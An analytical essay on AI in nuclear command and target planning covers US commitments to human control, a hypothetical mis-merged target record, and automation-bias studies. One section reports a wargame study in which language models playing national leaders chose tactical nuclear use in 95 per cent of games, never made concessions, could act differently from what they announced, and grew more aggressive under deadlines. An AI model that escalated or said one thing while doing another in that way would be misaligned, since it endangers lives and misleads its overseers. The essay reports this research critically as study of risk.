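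The article is about logistics, although its headline is about war plans. Its concrete examples come from Reed, whose command uses AI to predict how weather and sea conditions will affect a route. The command also uses AI to generate transport options faster, so that Correll's staff can start their own plans sooner.

Routing is closely related to nuclear mission planning, because a bomber on a long flight needs tankers in the right place. But neither commander said that AI had helped plan a nuclear strike. Correll switched to the future tense when discussing nuclear capabilities: "we will be very deliberate about the technology we will employ".

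Cotton's statements are mainly about plans. In October 2024 he said STRATCOM was developing decision-support tools that used AI and left people in charge, but he did not say that anyone was using the tools. In his 2025 testimony he said STRATCOM still had a gap to bridge before adopting AI in its nuclear systems, so it had presumably not adopted it there yet.

Job advertisements are weaker but more specific evidence. The New Republic found several from defence contractors. General Dynamics wanted an AI engineer to make command and control at STRATCOM less complex. Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher at the command's headquarters to work on bringing AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. DEFCON AI, a smaller company, wanted an expert on STRATCOM to help simulate the command's planning and decisions. Another advertisement was for an adviser on AI at a planning centre for the Tomahawk cruise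 missile.

The advertisements show that companies expected to need the staff they advertised for, but they do not establish the magazine's conclusion that the military is increasingly integrating AI into nuclear command and control. A company may advertise before it has won a contract, and a researcher may spend years on a tool that the command never uses. The Lockheed Martin post is the strongest evidence among them because it combines AI, the nuclear mission and STRATCOM's building.

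| Evidence | Subject | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correll and Reed in DefenseScoop, 2026 | Planning for routing and asset management | Confirmed use |
| Cotton's speech, 2024 | Decision-support tools in development | Stated intention |
| Cotton's testimony in Hays, 2025 | AI in the nuclear systems architecture | Stated intention |
| Neuman in TWZ, 2025 | AI in the next generation of NC3 | Stated intention, though only one general's |
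| Job advertisements in The New Republic | Command and control, simulation and the nuclear mission | Inference |

Shanahan reported in 2025 that he had found no evidence that states intended to put AI directly into NC3, which seems too strong as a claim about US intentions. Neuman had already said publicly that AI had to be part of the next NC3 system, and Cotton had told senators about adopting it in the nuclear architecture. Shanahan quotes other lines from Cotton's testimony, so he presumably did not count such general ambitions as a plan for a particular system.

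His finding has held up better as a statement about use. The only confirmed use in the table is in logistics, and there is no publicly confirmed case of STRATCOM using machine learning to choose a nuclear target, set an aimpoint or assign a weapon. Much of this work is secret, so the lack of a public case does not prove there is none.

### China, Russia, Britain and France

Much less is known about the other nuclear powers, and most of what is known concerns their promises. The leaders of China and the United States agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar commitment at the United Nations in 2022, but Shanahan points out that the text did not mention AI. A government could keep both promises while using machine learning in every step of target planning.

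McDonnell and colleagues inferred China's likely aims for nuclear AI by reasoning about what it would want, so their list does not describe what China already has.

Russia's best-known automated system is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers designed to get a launch order through if the country's leaders were dead. It dates from the 1980s, so it is evidence of an interest in automation, not of machine learning. Britain and France have no well-known system of this kind. Lin concluded in 2025 that no country's specific uses of AI in nuclear command were public knowledge.

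American officers are vague in public about rivals' AI, though they may know more from secret intelligence. In his 2024 speech, Cotton said he expected China's arsenal to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, but about AI he said only that adversaries were advancing. Satellites can photograph a new missile silo, but they can't show whether the planning software used inside a building relies on machine learning.

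So the fear of a faster rival probably rests more on what rivals could do than on knowledge of what they have done. The fear can still be rational. In the earlier example, the command adopted AI once it saw more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would, and it is hard to be two-thirds sure that a secretive opponent will not adopt it. Because of the same uncertainty, almost any level of progress by a rival, including none, could produce the same fear.

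Chinese and Russian officers face this problem too, but they have more information. They can read that an American general expects to lose without AI, that STRATCOM's commander is building decision-support tools, and that Lockheed Martin is hiring for the nuclear mission. Shanahan warns that the belief that a country is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising even if it is false. An American general who argues for modernisation money by talking about a race also gives planners in Beijing and Moscow a reason to ask for the same.

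## Whether a human decision at the end keeps humans in control

Governments usually answer fears about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a person will decide whether to use the weapons. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide. The promise addresses the fear that a machine will start a war on its own. But planning software helps determine a president's options hours or months before that decision.

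### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in what they require people to control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* quotes most of them. The last commitment in the table is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover choosing targets and building options? |
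|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Possibly |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever AI is in use | Probably not |
| French, British and US paper to a UN conference, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Possibly |
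| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Probably |

The answer for the posture review and the joint paper depends on the word "informing". A president decides partly by looking at the options, so building an option could count as critical to informing the decision. But neither text defines "critical", and a government could just as easily say that only early warning and the final briefing qualify. Lin considers it unclear whether the promise to keep a human in the loop covers target recommendations.

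The State Department planned to include almost the same clause in a declaration on responsible military AI that it wanted many countries to sign. Shanahan found the clause in the original draft but not in the published version, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

The British text anticipates AI in strategic systems and calls only for political control. That condition would still be met if a prime minister approved a plan that software had largely written. The Biden–Xi statement is narrower because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

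The UN resolution has the broadest scope. The Pentagon lists planning among the functions of NC3, so human control over NC3 systems should include control over planning software. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put human control into practice, but it does not bind them. The General Assembly recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies.

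These votes are poor evidence that nuclear states reject human control. The resolution calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and a government that relies on them is unlikely to endorse that claim. The United States, which voted no, also dislikes international rules on AI in general. Its delegation warned that a related resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Britain, France and China apparently object less to resolutions on military AI in general. When the Assembly adopted one by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations did not list them as opposing it or abstaining.

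The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB.

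A 2023 U.S. bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have banned spending on autonomous weapons systems that launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill, which would probably still have allowed a program that proposed targets for a planner to approve.

None of these texts requires the decision-maker to have a source of information other than the software. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human would be in the loop but would know only what the system reported.

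*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Soviet Perimeter system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion, then checked whether it could still reach the country's leaders. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimeter, the best-known example of nuclear automation, therefore left the last step to a person, but that person would have had little information beyond the system's own conclusion.

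### How software can shape a decision it does not make

Planning software affects a decision partly by filtering the evidence. If a program ranks 10,000 new images by importance and analysts have time for 500, the other 9,500 play no part in the plan. Even if the analysts examine all 500 carefully, they may miss an important image that the program ranked too low.

Software can also determine which options exist. A search program finds only the kinds of plan its developers allowed for. If they never included a strike with conventional missiles alone, the program will not produce one, even if it would have worked well. A president can reject every option, but must wait for new planning before ordering one that nobody has prepared.

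The order of the options matters too, and it can depend on a single number. Suppose option A has a 0.90 chance of destroying its targets and would kill 40,000 people, while option B has a 0.80 chance and would kill 10,000. A program scores each option by subtracting a penalty *w* from the chance of success for every 10,000 deaths:

score of A = 0.90 − 4*w*, and score of B = 0.80 − *w*.

If *w* is 0.02, A ranks first with a score of 0.82 against B's 0.78. If *w* is 0.05, B ranks first with 0.75 against A's 0.70, even though the facts about the two strikes are the same. A president who sees only the ranking would not know that such a small change in *w* could reverse it.

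Finally, the probabilities that software provides can look more complete than they are. A damage expectancy of 0.90 usually assumes that the target record is right. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the record describes the wrong building, the real figure is about 0.81. Neither figure accounts for how the enemy would respond, but a president in a hurry might read "90 per cent" as the chance that the strike will achieve its purpose.

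### One wrong record

Suppose an enemy missile brigade has a command post in the hills. An empty army bunker stands three kilometres away, at the edge of a town, and intelligence reports have called both places Site 12. A record-matching model gives a probability of 0.97 that the records for the two places describe the same site. The merged record lists the command post's function with the bunker's coordinates.

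| Step | What happens to the error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records | The model merges the two entries | An analyst who looks at photographs of both places |
| Choosing targets | A search for command posts returns the merged record | A planner who notices that the site has no aerials or guards |
| Setting the aimpoint | The optimiser finds the best aimpoint for the bunker | A planner who asks why a command post is so close to a town |
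| Assigning a weapon | The program finds a small weapon that can reach the aimpoint | Hardly anyone, since every calculation is valid |
| Estimating consequences | The model gives a damage expectancy of 0.90 | An analyst who compares the casualties with those in the last plan |
| Reviewing the plan | The option meets the written guidance | An officer who knows the area |
| Briefing the president | The option offers a 90 per cent chance of destroying the command post | An adviser who asks what the latest photograph shows |

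The strike would probably leave the real command post working and kill many people in the town. The seven steps would offer less protection than they seem to, because most of the people involved would be reading the same record.

Suppose five people review the target and each has an even chance of noticing the mistake. If their chances are independent, the error reaches the president only about 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose that only the first reviewer, who still has an even chance, sees the two original entries. The other four see the merged record and each have a 5 per cent chance of noticing. The error then reaches the president about 41 per cent of the time. Adding another reviewer who reads the merged record would cut that only to 39 per cent. Adding one who checks the photographs instead, with an even chance of noticing the mistake, would cut it to about 20 per cent.

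### Errors that spread through linked systems

In this example only one program made a mistake. Shanahan worries about many AI models embedded in connected systems, where a minor error in one can have a disproportionate effect on another. Suppose an image classifier labels an object as a launcher. A second model uses the label to estimate that a brigade has left its base, and a language model then writes in a summary that the enemy appears to be preparing to fire. The summary may sound more certain than the original label.

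Shanahan thinks stress would make people less likely to question such a summary, and that an enemy could exploit this. The enemy might fake a recording of a political leader, or use language models to produce disinformation that distorts warning indicators. He also writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. A command could therefore test each program separately and still not know how the programs would behave together.

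Shanahan accepts that some of these effects may differ little from those of older technology. He cites no documented case in which linked AI models misled a nuclear command, so he is warning of a plausible failure.

The best historical comparison is the false alarm of 1979, which involved no AI. A single wrong input, a training tape, produced a convincing picture of a Soviet attack. People recognized that the picture was false by looking beyond the sensor data. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would have given leaders false confidence in the picture.

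Planners need the same kind of outside evidence. If staff accidentally left exercise targets in the live database, two programs that read it would both identify those targets as real, and a planner would learn nothing more from the second program than from the first.

### Whether people notice when the computer is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest early study of this bias in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

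That 2022 survey covered the general public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant judged ten aircraft by the shape of their wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep or change their first answer.

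In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These rates include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

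Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study could not establish this. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust, because the researchers counted every failure to switch as a rejection. The number of trials is about what you would expect if they included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and the participant had no reason to switch.

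The test probably makes the cadets look safer than target planners would be. Every cadet formed an opinion before hearing the advice, but a planner who opens the record for Site 12 has no earlier opinion to compare it with. The test also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Several of the missed chances in the Site 12 example are errors of omission.

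The fictional AI was also wrong about half the time, while a good record-matching tool might be wrong once in a thousand. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A better tool makes fewer errors, but people may therefore be less likely to catch each one.

An organisation can produce the same result even if its staff are unbiased. If a command's procedures require planners to accept every match above 0.95, planners will accept Site 12 because they are following orders. Kahn and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

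### Language models that play national leaders

The widely quoted figure of 95 per cent comes from a King's College London study of a different problem, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

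On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without revealing the accident to the opponent.

The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent became less aggressive only a quarter of the time.

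All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and the accident rule escalated it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war. Claude never chose it, though it threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64 per cent of its games.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games with no fixed end, it was cautious and lost every time. When it knew which turn would be the last, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

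Payne's study is little evidence of whether AI can keep target records, because its models were competing against a rival in a game. Their willingness to threaten that rival doesn't show how often they would merge the wrong entries for a fuel depot. The models were also playing characters. Payne told them about their leader's temperament and, in some scenarios, warned that an opportunity might not come again.

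Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. But Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

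The results are more relevant to a program that recommends courses of action. If a planner's mention of a deadline can turn a cautious recommendation into an aggressive one, a command would need to test the same question with several descriptions of the time available. The companies have since released newer models that may behave differently, so the command would also need to repeat the tests with each new version.

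### Why a government might want less human control

Schwartz and Horowitz examined why a government might give up some human control, although most arguments about human control assume that governments want to keep it. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it, because others expect the leader to back down. An automatic launch system removes the chance to back down, which could make the threat more believable.

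They tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. Participants read a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that a computer would carry out automatically.

Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones. All three samples also gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than those left to people, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a later article for a general audience, states the result without that qualification, but the more cautious version is more reliable.

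The threat could also backfire. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending. The public, but not the members of Parliament, also thought an automated system was more likely than a human-controlled one to cause an accidental nuclear launch.

Participants in the experiment read that the system was automatic, but a real government would have to convince its opponent, who could not inspect the software. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but their finding suggests that a government could gain from appearing to break its promise of human control, even if it had kept that promise.

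### Replies from defenders of human review

People make many of the same mistakes without AI. A person loaded the training tape in 1979, and people let the target record for the school in Minab go out of date. People can also be wrong to overrule a computer. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. If software catches more errors than it causes, removing it to preserve human control could make a plan worse.

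Existing procedures also include several checks, such as the planners' briefings on targets and aimpoints and the rule that two independent sensor systems must detect an attack. The sensor rule protects better, because a fault in one system should not affect the other. A briefing on a target list mostly checks whether the plan follows the guidance, and Site 12 would pass that check.

Vaddi, the former arms control official, holds that using nuclear weapons is a political choice that no calculation can settle. This is a good reason to doubt that presidents would simply follow a ranking. A president might reject a strike with a 0.99 chance of success because an ally objects or because the deaths would be intolerable. But political judgement also depends on facts. If a president approves a strike on a command post in the hills, but it would actually hit a town, the president has not agreed to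 bomb the town, even if the order is clear, lawful and entirely human.

### Safeguards

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". The main proposals would catch different kinds of error.

Disclosure, which Shanahan wants for generative AI, is the easiest option. It would not be enough for Site 12, since the record-matching model is not generative and the rule might not apply to it. A general label would also soon become useless if it appeared on almost every document. It would be more helpful to record which entries a model changed, what they contained before and who approved the change, so that a reviewer could go straight to the two original entries.

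Independent checks can find errors that a label only suggests may exist, but they take time. In the earlier example of 7,000 target records with seven errors, an analyst who checks a random tenth of the records has only about a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The analyst would do more good by first checking records that a model had changed, targets near towns and targets that appear in many options. The analyst also has to use different evidence from that used to produce the record.

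Testing can measure how well people review the software's work. A command could plant known errors in a copy of the target database and count how many its planners found. This would cover the errors of omission that the West Point experiment could not, though tests are weakest against errors nobody has anticipated. Shanahan also wants teams that deliberately try to break the systems, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient.

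AI can also strengthen human control in some jobs. Lin's example is the programme for deciding which Americans are reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. It requires continuous evaluation, which produces a lot of information, and AI could flag worrying items for a person to review. AI could also help recognise people at a secure entrance, for instance by the way they walk.

Excluding AI is the strictest safeguard, and nearly everyone accepts it for the launch decision. Lin's conditions are also a reason not to use AI to recommend courses of action in a crisis. A country can impose such limits on itself, but Lin thinks an international agreement is very unlikely, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it, and a government could disguise the code's purpose.

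A ban on AI prevents an error only if it covers the step where the error begins. In the Site 12 example, banning AI from weapon assignment, option ranking and the launch decision would have changed nothing, because the mistake was already in the record. An analyst with both photographs and ten minutes to compare them would have had a much better chance of stopping it.
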